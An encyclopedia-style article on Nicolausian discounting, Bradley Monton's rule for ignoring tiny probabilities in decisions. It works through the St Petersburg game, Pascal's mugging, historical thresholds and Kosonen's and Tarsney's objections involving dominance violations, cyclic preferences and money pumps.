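# Nicolausian discounting: Bradley Monton's rule for ignoring tiny probabilities

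## What is Nicolausian discounting, and what problem is it meant to solve?

Nicolausian discounting is a rule in decision theory under which an agent treats every sufficiently small probability as zero, however good or bad the possible outcome, and then decides as usual based on the remaining possibilities. The rule is meant to stop remote chances of enormous payoffs from determining a decision. The philosopher Bradley Monton named it in a 2019 paper, *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, after the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested the idea in 1714.

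The usual rule for choosing between options is to maximize expected utility. In decision theory, a prospect is an option that may turn out in different ways. A state is a way the world might be that settles how the option turns out, an outcome is what the agent ends up with, and utility is a number that measures how good that outcome is. The expected utility of a prospect is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a ticket pays 50 units of utility if its holder draws a red ball from an urn and nothing if the ball is white, and one ball in ten is red. The two possible colours are the states, and the ticket's expected utility is (0.1 × 50) + (0.9 × 0) = 5. Someone who maximizes expected utility would therefore choose the ticket over a sure 4 units, but not over a sure 6.

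The essay *Expected Utility Maximization* represents each outcome as a skyscraper whose base area is its probability and whose height is its utility, so its volume is what the outcome adds to the total expected utility. A tower with a tiny base can have more volume than a whole city block if it is tall enough, so a very improbable outcome can outweigh many likelier ones if its utility is large enough.

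In *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, a doctoral thesis that examines Monton's rule under the name Probability Discounting, Kosonen (2022) sets out two standard arguments for maximizing expected utility. The first is that over a long run of gambles, the average payoff will very probably be close to the expected utility, so maximizing is overwhelmingly likely to be the best policy. The second is that anyone whose preferences are complete and transitive, and satisfy two further conditions called Independence and Continuity, chooses as if maximizing expected utility. Many theorists take these four conditions to be requirements of rationality.

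### The St Petersburg game and Pascal's mugging

In the St Petersburg game a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and wins 2^n dollars, where n is the number of tosses. Heads on the first toss pays $2 and has probability 1/2; heads on the second pays $4 and has probability 1/4; on the third, $8 and 1/8. Every possible outcome therefore adds exactly one dollar to the expectation:

(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + … = ∞

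An agent whose utility equals money should pay any finite price to play a single round, even though the prize is $4 or less three times out of four.

The St Petersburg game is just as troubling when it is finite, as Pruss (2023) points out in *Is St Petersburg really a paradox of infinity?* His version has a fixed maximum number of tosses and pays nothing if heads never comes up. Each permitted toss adds a dollar to the expected value, so a game that stops after a million tosses has an expected value of a million dollars. A player who pays that price comes out ahead only if the first nineteen tosses all land tails, which is about one chance in 524,000. According to a reader's comment under Pruss's post, Monton's paper also contains a truncated game, but that one still pays out if the coin never lands heads.

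The philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected that no bank could honour the promise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* reports that Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson answered this objection. They argue that the expectation stays infinite as long as the player has a credence (degree of belief) above zero that the bank can pay, because any positive fraction of infinity is infinite.

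Pascal's mugging involves only finite payoffs. Nick Bostrom published the case in 2009, drawing on informal discussions by Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. A mugger promises Pascal a thousand quadrillion happy days in the Seventh Dimension in return for ten livres. Pascal thinks the mugger is almost certainly lying. But if Pascal gives even a one in a quadrillion chance that the mugger will keep his promise, the offer is worth 1,000 happy days in expectation, which is worth far more to him than ten livres. If Pascal's credence is lower than that, the mugger can make up for it by promising more days.

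Some philosophers think an expected utility maximizer can still keep the money. Peter Baumann argues that Pascal's credence in the promise should fall faster than the promised utility rises. Robin Hanson has proposed a penalty of this kind for promises that affect vast numbers of people, since hardly anyone in a world with that many people can have power over all the others. Kosonen notes that Hanson's reasoning is less persuasive when the happy days belong to Pascal himself, because it isn't surprising that a person has special control over their own future. Hiller and Hasan reply with "many muggers", the idea that if Pascal refuses, he might receive many other rewards that are just as improbable and just as large as the one the stranger has made salient. This works only if the unmentioned chances balance the mentioned one, and a person who hears an explicit offer may reasonably treat it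 as slight evidence for that reward.

Both cases reflect a general view that philosophers call fanaticism. It holds that for any finite utility u and any probability p above zero, however small, there is a finite utility U so large that a chance p of U, and otherwise nothing, is better than u for certain. The essay *Tiny probabilities of great value* gives the example of a sure Utopia, which on this view is worse than a minute chance of a sufficiently superior Mega Utopia. Expected utility theory implies fanaticism if utility has no upper limit, because the gamble has the higher expected utility whenever U is greater than u/p. For example, a one-in-a-billion chance of a prize is better than a sure 100 units if the prize is worth more than 100 billion units. Kosonen adds a negative counterpart, on which a tiny chance of something terrible enough is worse than the certainty of something bad.

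The oldest solution is that extra money is worth less to people the more they have. Gabriel Cramer suggested in 1728 that utility might grow with the square root of wealth, which made a game with prizes of 1, 2, 4, 8 coins and so on worth about 2.9 coins. Daniel Bernoulli, Nicolaus's cousin, proposed a logarithm in 1738. Neither proposal solves the problem when the prize is something that need not lose value as it accumulates, such as extra days of life. A fixed ceiling on utility does block fanaticism, but it has odd results in ethics. Kosonen explains that once utility is near the ceiling, an even chance of vastly more happy lives may not make up for an even chance of one more headache.

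### Monton's proposal

Monton changes the procedure for choosing but not the utilities. He holds that we should first discount very small probabilities to zero, regardless of the utilities attached to them, and then maximize expected utility. "Discount" here means ignoring a remote possibility entirely, whereas economists who discount future benefits only give them less weight.

The rule applies to decisions, not beliefs. A Nicolausian discounter may still think the mugger has a minute chance of being honest, and may even estimate that chance. Kosonen distinguishes this from the suggestion that an agent should assign the St Petersburg game a probability of zero, which seems ad hoc to her because credences should depend on evidence, not on the trouble they cause. Rethink Priorities' *an epistemic defense of rounding down* gives epistemic reasons for sometimes treating tiny probabilities as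 zero, whereas Monton's own reason is practical and concerns what happens to people who don't discount them.

Monton argues that in some situations expected utility maximizers "needlessly end up (with high probability) poor and on death's door". They give up everything they own for one round of the St Petersburg game, or for the mugger's promise, and almost certainly get next to nothing back. Since they could have declined, he concludes that we should not be maximizers of that sort.

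Kosonen gives an extreme example. Satan offers Pascal the toss of a biased coin. If it lands heads, a thousand googolplex happy planets will be created (a googolplex is 1 followed by a googol zeros, and a googol is 1 followed by a hundred zeros). If it lands tails, everyone on Earth will suffer excruciating pain for fifty years, and then Satan will return with the same offer. There is time for 20 million tosses, and the chance that at least one lands heads is one in a googolplex. The expected value of the whole series is about a thousand happy planets, so Pascal accepts every time, even though the result will almost certainly be a billion years of torture.

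In this story, the long-run argument for maximizing expected utility also counts against maximizing. The argument was that maximizing is overwhelmingly likely to be the best policy. Here, sending Satan away is overwhelmingly likely to be the best policy, and Pascal cannot play enough tosses for his average payoff to approach the expected utility.

Pascal can reply, as Kosonen has him do, that he made the right choice on the information he had. A committed expected utility maximizer has already given the near-certain suffering its full weight, and still found that the tiny chance of the planets outweighs it. Monton's objection has force only for someone who thinks the near-certainty of a terrible result matters beyond its contribution to expected utility. Most people do seem to think so when they look at these cases, but the argument relies on that judgement and doesn't prove its conclusion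 from premises a maximizer accepts.

Monton admits that he has no "perfectly rational, reasonable decision theory to hand you just yet (sorry)". One gap is that it is hard to say which probabilities count as small, since anyone can describe a possibility in more or less detail. Another is how to handle repeated decisions. According to the forum essay *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, which defends the rule, Monton thinks that an agent should evaluate them together rather than one at a time, but declines to describe how.

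### Where to draw the line

Nicolaus Bernoulli first posed the problem in a letter of September 1713 to the French mathematician Pierre Rémond de Montmort. In his version, A rolls a die until a six comes up and pays B one coin if it takes one roll, two if it takes two, four if it takes three, doubling with each extra roll. Each term in B's expectation is five thirds of the one before, so the sum grows without limit. Montmort replied that such problems "have no difficulty" and never did the calculation. In 1714 Nicolaus suggested that cases with a very small probability "must be neglected and counted for nulls", even where they give a very great expectation. He said this deserved careful examination, but he didn't say how small the probability had to be. Cramer replaced the die with a coin in a letter of 1728, and the problem was later named the St. Petersburg paradox, after the academy journal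 that printed Daniel Bernoulli's article.

The naturalist Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon supplied one in 1777, in an essay on "moral arithmetic" that Hey, Neugebauer and Pasca translated into English in *Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon’s ‘Essays on Moral Arithmetic’*. Buffon looked for a risk that sensible people ignore. A man of fifty-six who believes himself healthy gives no thought to dying within the next twenty-four hours, yet the odds against it in the mortality tables were only 10,189 to 1. Buffon rounded this off and treated any event with a probability of 1 in 10,000 or less as "morally impossible".

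The historian Edward Gibbon accepted the observation about fifty-six-year-olds but drew the opposite conclusion. In *Memoirs of My Life and Writings* (1796), he wrote that our calm "is the effect of thoughtlessness, rather than of reflection". He asked his readers to imagine a public lottery that picks one person for immediate death, with their own name on one of the ten thousand tickets, and few people would feel easy about that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same objection more abstractly, saying that Buffon infers what people ought to ignore from what they do ignore, which requires the further premise that everyday reactions to risk are rational.

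Condorcet also derived his threshold, 1 in 144,768, from mortality figures. A man of forty-seven is slightly more likely to die within a day than a man of thirty-seven, and the threshold is the difference between the two probabilities. Condorcet thought nobody would worry about that difference. This basis is a little better than Buffon's, because people could know about the increase in risk and still ignore it, but it also depends on how people happen to feel.

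Monton's suggested threshold, which Kosonen reports as 1 in 2 quadrillion, is some 200 billion times smaller than Buffon's. It is slightly higher than the chance of tossing fifty-one tails in a row (about 1 in 2.3 quadrillion). Monton considers the threshold subjective within reason, so two people may set different thresholds without either being mistaken. Critics reply that any such threshold is arbitrary. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* credits Monton with a partial remedy for the abruptness of the cutoff, which is to reduce the weight of a probability smoothly to zero as it nears the threshold, so that a probability just above it already counts for almost nothing.

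If the threshold is sharp and utility equals money, each outcome of the St Petersburg game with a probability at or above the threshold adds one dollar to the game's expected value. Under each proposal, the game's value in dollars is therefore the number of such outcomes.

| Threshold | Last toss that counts | Prize on that toss | Value of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon, 1 in 10,000 | 13th | $8,192 | $13 |
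| Condorcet, 1 in 144,768 | 17th | $131,072 | $17 |
| Monton, 1 in 2 quadrillion | 50th | about $1.1 quadrillion | $50 |

These figures give the remaining outcomes zero weight. If the agent also scales up the surviving probabilities so that they add up to one, Buffon's $13 rises by less than a cent. It is more awkward that the game has a 1 in 8,192 chance of going beyond the thirteenth toss, which is above Buffon's threshold, even though each individual outcome beyond that toss is below it.

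Making the threshold a thousand times smaller adds only about ten dollars to the price of the game. A person might at least consider paying any of the three prices, although Monton's $50 is above the 20 coins that Nicolaus Bernoulli thought nobody of good sense would give. With the mugger, the threshold determines whether Pascal pays at all. If he gives the stranger one chance in a quadrillion, he need not pay under Buffon's threshold or Condorcet's, but under a sharp threshold of 1 in 2 quadrillion his credence still counts in full, and he must pay.

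Nicholas J. J. Smith had already defended a milder version of the rule in *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?* (2014), which addresses the Pasadena game. In this relative of the St Petersburg game, the player wins 2^n/n units if the number of tosses, n, is odd and loses 2^n/n if it is even. The terms of the expectation are 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on. In that order they sum to about 0.69, but rearranging them can produce any total, so the game has no definite expected utility. Smith's method, which he calls Truncation, drops outcomes whose probability is below a threshold. This leaves a finite list of terms, which has the same sum in any order.

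Smith argues for ignoring outcomes with tiny probabilities on the grounds that no norm can require infinite precision. Decision theory already has a norm of ignoring outcomes with probability zero, so he reasons that there must be some tolerance around zero within which ignoring an outcome still satisfies that norm. He allows the tolerance to differ from one lottery to the next.

Smith's principle permits discounting, whereas Monton's rule requires it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, someone who agrees with Smith can still pay a fortune to play the St Petersburg game, one of the cases that prompted Monton's rule, without being irrational under Smith's principle. Monton thinks such a person has made a mistake. The point about precision cannot support that conclusion, because an agent who need not keep track of a one-in-a-quadrillion chance does nothing wrong by keeping track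 of it anyway.

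## Which small probabilities does the rule tell us to ignore?

An agent applying the rule needs a threshold, and also has to decide whether to compare it with the probability of a single outcome, of a state, or of getting any outcome at least as good as a given one. In the fourth chapter of *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, Kosonen considers these options and finds that most lead to choices that look plainly irrational. Her examples use much higher thresholds than anyone has proposed, which keeps the arithmetic short, and treat utility as equal to money.

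### Ignoring unlikely outcomes

Kosonen calls the simplest version Naive Discounting. The agent removes every outcome whose probability is below the threshold, divides the remaining probabilities by their sum so that they add up to one, and calculates expected utility with the new probabilities.

Which probabilities the rule ignores depends on how finely outcomes are described. Winning $10 on a coin toss has a probability of one half, but winning $10 with the coin coming to rest on one exact spot on the floor has a tiny one. With enough detail, every outcome falls below the threshold, and the rule would have the agent ignore all of them. Kosonen proposes treating two outcomes as different only if the agent prefers one to the other. Someone who doesn't care where the coin lands must then count all the $10 wins as one outcome. Winning a dollar and eating an apple are also one outcome for a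 person who likes them equally.

This gets rid of irrelevant detail, but it doesn't help when the agent cares about every difference. In *How to discount small probabilities*, Pruss (2022) describes a game in which the player receives a randomly chosen whole number of dollars from −1 to some large number N. If N is 19,998, the game has 20,000 equally likely payoffs, which average $9,998.50, and the player can lose at most a dollar. Yet each payoff has a probability of 1 in 20,000, below Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000. A naive discounter who uses that threshold would ignore all of them and see no reason to play.

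The agent could lower the threshold until at least one outcome counts. Kosonen points out that even this fails for an ideally sharp dart thrown at a board on which every point yields a different utility, because the probability of hitting any given point may be zero. She grants that such cases are rare in practice. Lowering the threshold also causes a problem in Pruss's game, because an agent who counts a 1 in 20,000 chance of a few thousand dollars must also count a 1 in 20,000 chance of an astronomical prize.

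Naive Discounting also violates statewise dominance, the principle that one option is better than another if it turns out at least as well in every state and better in some possible state. Suppose one ticket pays a million dollars with a probability just below the threshold and nothing otherwise, while a second ticket always pays nothing. A naive discounter is indifferent between them, although the first cannot turn out worse than the second and might turn out far better.

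Kosonen reports two replies from Monton. One is to add dominance to the rule as a separate requirement. The other is that expected utility theory has a similar fault, so violating dominance should not count specially against discounting. If a dart has zero probability of hitting a chosen point, an expected utility maximizer gives no weight to a million dollars payable if the dart hits it, even though it might. The comparison is limited, because the discounter also ignores small positive probabilities, which expected utility theory can take into account.

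An obvious repair is to use the ignored outcomes as tiebreakers. Under Kosonen's Lexical Discounting, the agent first compares the discounted expected utilities of two options and, if these are equal, compares their ordinary expected utilities. The agent now prefers the million-dollar ticket to the blank one. But the repair fails in the following case, where the discounted expected utilities are not equal. A machine draws a number from 1 to 100, and the agent chooses between two options, A and B.

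| Number drawn | Probability | A pays | B pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 49 | 0.49 | $10 | $10 |
| 50 | 0.01 | $10 | $100 |
| 51 | 0.01 | $100 | $100 |
| 52 to 100 | 0.49 | $0 | $0 |

B pays $90 more than A if the number is 50 and exactly the same otherwise, so B dominates A. With a threshold of 0.03, the agent ignores the $100 prize in both options, since its probability is 0.01 under A and 0.02 under B. The remaining probabilities give these values:

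A: (0.50 × 10) / 0.99 ≈ 5.05

B: (0.49 × 10) / 0.98 = 5.00

The agent therefore chooses A without using the tiebreaker. Raising the prize on number 50 from $10 to $100 has made the option look worse, because the agent counts that number when the prize is $10 but ignores it when the prize is $100. A prize of a million dollars on 50 and 51 would leave B's score at exactly 5.00.

Monton's suggestion of a separate dominance requirement does deal with this case. The agent could discard every dominated option, including A, before discounting. Kosonen finds such a filter ad hoc, though she grants that some people may accept it for its better verdicts. The filter also fails if the case changes slightly. If B costs the agent one cent whenever the number is between 52 and 100, B no longer dominates A. The filter then keeps both options, and the agent again mistakenly chooses A, by 5.05 to about 4.995.

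### Ignoring unlikely states

The discounter can avoid the mistake by ignoring unlikely states instead of unlikely outcomes. In the choice between A and B, the numbers 50 and 51 each have a probability below the threshold, so the agent ignores both numbers when evaluating either option. A and B then tie, and the tiebreaker favours B.

As with outcomes, we can describe states finely enough to make every one improbable. Kosonen again uses utilities to address this. The agent treats several states as one if each option under comparison has the same utility in all of them. How the agent divides states then depends on the options being compared, which can make the agent's preferences cyclic.

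In another draw from 1 to 100, the threshold is 0.02, and a probability of exactly 0.02 still counts. Option X pays $1,000 on a 1 or 2 and nothing otherwise. Option Y always pays $10. Option Z pays $1,000 on a 1 and $1 otherwise.

| Comparison | States | Ignored | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 1–2; 3–100 | none | X wins, $20 to $10 |
| Y and Z | 1; 2–100 | 1 | Y wins, $10 to $1 |
| Z and X | 1; 2; 3–100 | 1 and 2 | Z wins, $1 to $0 |

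X gives the same outcome for the numbers 1 and 2, and so does Y, so when the agent compares X with Y, the two numbers form a single state that is just probable enough to count. Z gives different outcomes for 1 and 2, so when the agent compares Z with X, the numbers become two states of probability 0.01 each, and the agent ignores both. The agent now prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. If offered all three, the agent has no best option, because whichever one they pick, they prefer one of the others.

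The agent could divide up the states just once, considering all the available options together. With X, Y and Z available, the numbers 1 and 2 are again separate states and the agent ignores both, which makes Y the best at $10. This removes the circle, but the agent would still choose X over Y if Z were not available, so adding an option they don't want makes them switch from X to Y.

Another possibility is to compare each option only with the status quo, so that the other options make no difference. This brings back the problem with A and B. Compared with getting nothing, A pays $10 on every number from 1 to 50, so 50 belongs to a large state and counts. B pays $100 on 50 and 51, which together form a state of probability 0.02, and the agent ignores it. A again scores 5.05 and B 5.00, so the dominated option wins.

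State Discounting also makes the source of the randomness matter. Kosonen replaces the number generator with two separate coins, one for each option, that can land on their edges. A pays $10 on heads (probability 0.50), nothing on tails (0.49) and $100 on the edge (0.01). B has the same payoffs, with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Every combination in which either coin lands on its edge has a probability below the threshold of 0.03. Ignoring those combinations makes A worth $5.05 and B worth $5.00, so even a discounter who chose B when one number generator settled both now chooses A, although each option's payoffs and probabilities are the same as before. B still gives the same chance as A of at least $10 and a greater chance of $100, so choosing A violates stochastic dominance, which compares the chances of getting at least a given payoff, regardless of which states produce it.

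### Trimming the tails

Tail Discounting avoids these results by looking at where an outcome stands among all the possible outcomes of its prospect, from worst to best. Kosonen takes the idea from Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas. The procedure has five steps:

1. Put the prospect's outcomes in order from worst to best.
2. Remove an amount of probability equal to the threshold from the worst end, and the same amount from the best end. If the cut falls partway through an outcome, keep the rest of that outcome's probability.
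3. Divide the remaining probabilities by their sum.
4. Calculate the expected utility.
5. If two prospects tie, compare their ordinary expected utilities.

With a threshold of 0.03, the rule removes 0.03 of probability from the worst outcomes and 0.03 from the best. A's chance of nothing falls from 0.49 to 0.46. A also loses its whole 0.01 chance of $100, and its chance of $10 falls by 0.02 to 0.48. B's chance of nothing also falls by 0.03 to 0.46. B loses its whole 0.02 chance of $100, and its chance of $10 falls by 0.01 to 0.48. Both prospects are therefore worth (0.48 × 10) / 0.94, or about 5.1. The ordinary expected utilities are 6 for A and 6.9 for B, so the agent chooses B.

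The earlier rules failed because improving a prize could make them ignore other probability. This rule always removes the same amount of probability from each end of the distribution. If B is at least as good as A at every rank, from worst to best, it remains at least as good after the trimming, and the tiebreaker decides between them if they are then equal. Describing the outcomes in fine detail doesn't cause problems either. In Pruss's game with 20,000 payoffs, Buffon's threshold removes two numbers from each end and leaves the average at $9,998.50.

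A tail discounter with Buffon's threshold ignores only the top 1 in 10,000 of the probability, where the payoffs are highest. The St Petersburg game has a 1 in 8,192 chance of going beyond the thirteenth toss, which is more than the threshold, so part of the chance that it ends on the fourteenth toss still counts. The game is therefore worth about $13.36 to this agent.

Pruss's own amendment is closely related. He considers having an agent ignore unlikely possibilities until their combined probability reaches the threshold, but objects that this leaves open which ones to ignore. In his game the agent could begin with the smallest payoffs, the largest, or some in the middle. Pruss instead limits utilities at both ends, allotting half the threshold to each. He finds the smallest value T for which the chance of a higher utility is at most half the threshold, and the largest value t for which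 the chance of a lower utility is at most half the threshold. The agent then replaces every utility above T with T and every utility below t with t. The agent's choice of zero point and unit for utility doesn't affect which outcomes are changed, just as the hottest day of the year is the same in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

Pruss's method moves extreme outcomes towards the middle, whereas Tail Discounting removes them. The difference is slight for A and B. If the agent cuts 0.03 from each end, the $100 prize becomes $10 in both gambles, and each is worth $5.10. Pruss doesn't mention a tiebreaker, and without one the agent would be indifferent between A and B even though B dominates A.

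Pruss also suggests trimming policies instead of single decisions. Someone with an endless future who keeps turning down the same small chance of a huge benefit will almost surely miss out on infinite value. A policy of always accepting has a good chance of winning at some point, so an agent who evaluates the whole policy no longer trims the benefit away.

Tail Discounting still has a serious weakness with Pascal's mugger. It stops Pascal from paying only if the promised reward lies in the top tail of his possible outcomes. Suppose Pascal believes he has a one per cent chance of going to Heaven, and thinks Heaven is at least as good as a thousand quadrillion happy days. If his threshold for ignoring probabilities is much lower than one per cent, a reward of that size is not in the tail, and Kosonen concludes that he should pay.

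She also describes rules that discount the gains and losses an option brings relative to the status quo. One of them, Baseline Stochastic Discounting, lets Pascal keep his money whatever he believes about Heaven, because a gain as large as the one the mugger promises remains very unlikely. But this rule sometimes violates stochastic dominance, one of the faults Tail Discounting was meant to avoid. Tail Discounting violates the Independence axiom and so exposes the agent to a money pump.

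### Cibinel's dilemma

Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, argues that the difficulty is general. Some lotteries consist entirely of improbable outcomes that nobody should ignore, so discounters need a procedure for distinguishing these from the improbable outcomes they may ignore. Cibinel claims that any such procedure either gives fanatical verdicts as bad as those of expected utility theory or gives discounters cyclic preferences like those among X, Y and Z.

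Tail Discounting counts as fanatical. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) explains why by distinguishing small probabilities from small differences in probability. The mugger offers Pascal a prize he would otherwise almost certainly not get, whereas a voter's preferred candidate already has a reasonable chance of winning, which one more vote raises very slightly. Tarsney thinks that anyone who objects to giving up a sure good for a tiny chance should object equally to giving it up for a tiny increase in a middling chance.

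Suppose an agent has an even chance of winning a prize, and otherwise gets nothing. They can either add one unit of utility to whatever they receive, or raise the chance of the prize by one in a trillion. An expected utility maximizer takes the extra chance if the prize is worth more than a trillion units. A tail discounter with Buffon's threshold removes a probability of 0.0001 from each end of the range of outcomes, but the extra chance lies in the middle, so it isn't removed. Dividing by the remaining 0.9998 slightly increases its weight, so the tail discounter takes it if the prize is worth more than 999.8 billion units. However small the extra chance is, the tail discounter will prefer it to the sure gain if the prize is large enough.

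The discounter might let the threshold vary with the context, as Smith does. Cibinel argues that this leads back to either fanatical verdicts or cycles. With the even chance, for example, if the agent lowers the threshold for both options, the calculation approaches ordinary expected utility. If they raise it, the middle of the distribution makes up a larger share of what remains, and the extra chance counts for more. No threshold lets the agent refuse the gamble for every size of prize.

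To refuse it, the agent must ignore the small difference itself and prefer a sure improvement to any sufficiently small shift in probability. Tarsney proves that a general policy of doing this leads to cyclic preferences if every outcome could be better and the agent prefers a better sure outcome to a worse one. A wheel with three equally likely slots illustrates the cycle. The numbers are years of happy life, and a one-in-three chance stands in for a negligible one.

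| Option | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| After one swap | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| After two swaps | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| After three swaps | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each swap adds a year in two slots and takes away three years in the other. An agent who ignores the single bad slot accepts every swap, and goes from a guaranteed four years to three. Since they prefer four years to three, their preferences form a circle. With 10,000 slots, each swap adds one year in 9,999 of them and takes away 10,000 years in the last. The agent goes from a guaranteed 10,001 years to 10,000.

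A tail discounter with Buffon's threshold avoids this loss. After the first swap, the one bad slot lies in the bottom tail, so the agent ignores it and values the wheel at 10,002 years. After the second swap, there are two bad slots and the agent can ignore only one, so the value drops to about 10,001.9997 years. The agent therefore refuses the second swap. But this means refusing an extra year in 9,999 slots out of 10,000 because of a 1 in 10,000 chance of a large loss, and Buffon wanted a threshold to stop chances of that size from deciding the matter.

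Cibinel concludes that, unless someone finds a general framework that vindicates discounting, philosophers must either accept the drawbacks of fanaticism or doubt that a normative theory of decision is possible at all. In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, Tarsney (2026) explores what accepting cycles would involve. Under his rule, Quantile Discounting, the agent orders each prospect's results from worst to best and compares the two prospects rank by rank. The agent ignores one prospect's advantage if it covers a small enough share of the ranks and the other prospect is better over a large enough share. The rule gives the anti-fanatical answer in the even-chance case, but an agent who follows it accepts every swap on the wheel.

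Tarsney regards cyclic preferences as a serious drawback, though he doesn't entirely rule out accepting them. The cycles can be extremely long. Someone who ignores only probability differences smaller than one in a quadrillion need not have any cycle shorter than a quadrillion steps, and a swindler would need about that many offers to profit from such a cycle.

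## What happens when small chances add up over many choices or many people?

Someone who uses Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000 ignores a 1 in 20,000 risk of serious injury, and so would run that risk for any benefit, however small. If they face the risk once a day and consider each day separately, they ignore it every time. Over 10,000 days, or a little over 27 years, their chance of at least one injury is 1 − (1 − 1/20,000)^10,000, or about 39 per cent.

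Yoaav Isaacs raised a problem about repeated choices in *Mind* in 2016. According to Kosonen, Smith and Monton replied that an agent should evaluate relevantly similar choices together, and should not ignore a risk whose total probability across them is above the threshold. For example, if the threshold is 1 in 10,000 and a daily risk adds up to just under that over two days but exceeds it over three, anyone who expects to face the risk on at least three days has to take it into account from the start.

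That is the right answer in this case, but much depends on which choices count as similar. People run thousands of small risks of different kinds over a lifetime. If all these risks count as similar, their total will usually be above the threshold, and the agent will hardly ever ignore any of them. If only nearly identical risks count as similar, the agent can ignore a large total risk as long as it comes from varied sources.

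Over a series of choices, chances large enough to count can also combine into a tiny one. Kosonen imagines a discounter whose threshold is just below 1 in 100 and who is offered a 1 in 100 chance of $10, with a loss of one cent otherwise. If they win, the next offer is a 1 in 100 chance of $10,000 against a loss of $10, and after that a 1 in 100 chance of $10 million against a loss of $10,000. Each gamble is attractive by itself, so an agent who never looks ahead accepts them all. They are then pursuing a one-in-a-million chance of $10 million, although under their rule they should ignore chances thousands of times larger.

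### The money pump

Looking ahead doesn't always protect discounters from money pumps. In *Probability discounting and money pumps*, Kosonen (2024) attributes this vulnerability to their violation of Independence. This axiom holds that if X is better than Y, then any chance of X is better than the same chance of Y when the alternative in both gambles is Z. Since Z is the same in both, it should make no difference.

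In her thesis, Kosonen gives an example with three options. A is nothing for certain, B is an even gamble between gaining $1 and losing $1,000,000, and C is $1 for certain. The gamble "A-or-C" gives A with probability 0.02 and C with probability 0.98, and "B-or-C" is the same but with B in place of A. An agent uses Tail Discounting with a threshold of 0.01, which trims the best and worst ends of a prospect.

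| Gamble | Possible results | Value after trimming |
|---|---|---|
| A | nothing for certain | $0 |
| B | 0.50 gain $1; 0.50 lose $1,000,000 | −$499,999.50 |
| A-or-C | 0.98 gain $1; 0.02 nothing | about $0.99 |
| B-or-C | 0.99 gain $1; 0.01 lose $1,000,000 | $1.00 |

Trimming removes only half of A-or-C's chance of yielding nothing, so its expected value is (0.97 × 1) / 0.98, or about 0.99. It removes all of B-or-C's chance of a loss, so its expected value is (0.98 × 1) / 0.98 = 1. The agent therefore prefers A to B but prefers B-or-C to A-or-C, which violates Independence. The agent would still prefer B-or-C if the possible loss were a billion dollars.

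A trader can exploit these preferences. Suppose the agent holds B-or-C. The trader offers to swap it for an identical gamble for a fee of half a cent. If the agent accepts, there are no more offers. If the agent declines, a random event with probability 0.02 determines whether they get B or C. If they get B, the trader lets them swap it for A for free.

The agent works backwards from the later choice. They know that they would swap B for A, so declining the first offer gives them A-or-C, worth about 99 cents. Accepting gives them B-or-C less the fee, worth 99.5 cents, so they accept, paying to give up a swap they would have been glad to make. But if they had declined both offers, they would have kept B-or-C for free and been half a cent better off however the gamble turned out.

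Smith and Monton's reply has no effect here, because the two choices together involve only one 0.01 chance of losing a million dollars. The agent is already ignoring that chance, and there are no others to add to it.

A common remedy for money pumps is resolute choice, which means making a plan and keeping to it unless something unexpected happens. A resolute agent would plan to decline both offers and so keep the half cent. Kosonen objects that, if the random event occurs, this plan requires the agent to keep an even chance of losing a million dollars for a possible gain of one dollar, when they could instead be sure of neither gaining nor losing anything. She thinks no reasonable view recommends this, and points out that with other numbers the loss could be as large as one likes and almost certain.

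Defenders of resolute choice can say that a plan is supposed to justify choices that would be foolish by themselves, but Kosonen thinks this choice is too extreme for that. She adds that even an agent who rejects resolute choice would, if they could, commit at the outset to keeping B, without waiting to find out whether the event had occurred. She considers that irrational, but acknowledges a possible reply in a footnote, which is that calling the commitment irrational may just be another way of saying that it is irrational to prefer B-or-C to A-or-C, the point in dispute. The reply has some force because the commitment carries a 1 in 100 risk of the loss at the outset, and the agent's rule is to ignore risks of that size.

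Myopic choice, which means ignoring the later choice, protects the agent from this trader but not from one who works in the opposite direction. An agent who starts with A-or-C will pay half a cent to exchange it for B-or-C. If they then get B, they swap it for A, so they are back to the gamble they started with but have lost half a cent.

The sums in this example are small, and they shrink with the threshold. Under Monton's threshold of 1 in 2 quadrillion, C would have to be worth about $20 trillion before the agent would pay the trader one cent. The money pump therefore reveals an inconsistency in the rule but poses little practical danger to people who follow it. Kosonen notes that expected utility maximizers whose utilities have no upper limit are also exposed to money pumps. They violate a version of Independence that covers mixtures of infinitely many gambles.

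### Negligible for each person, likely for someone

Small chances also add up when one act affects many people. In Kosonen's example, someone fires a gun into the air in celebration above a crowd of 20,000 people. Everyone enjoys a few seconds of excitement. The falling bullet will almost certainly hit somebody, but each person's own risk is only about 1 in 20,000. If each person ignores a risk that small, the shot counts as better for every one of them, even though it is clearly worse for the crowd as a whole.

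Discounters must therefore reject Ex Ante Pareto, the principle that a prospect is better overall if it is better for each person. Otherwise they would have to permit terrible injuries in return for trivial pleasures. Someone who adds up expected utilities doesn't face this conflict, because 20,000 risks of 1 in 20,000 amount to one expected injury whether the people are considered separately or together.

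Kosonen uses this result in population ethics against an argument for the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that a large enough population of lives barely worth living is better than a smaller population of wonderful lives. Jacob Nebel derives it from the premises that being sure of a mediocre life is better for a person than having a tiny chance of a wonderful one, and that whatever is better for everyone who might exist is better overall. Kosonen accepts the first premise but rejects the second because, as with the bullet, each person's chance of a wonderful life may be negligible even though someone is certain to have one.

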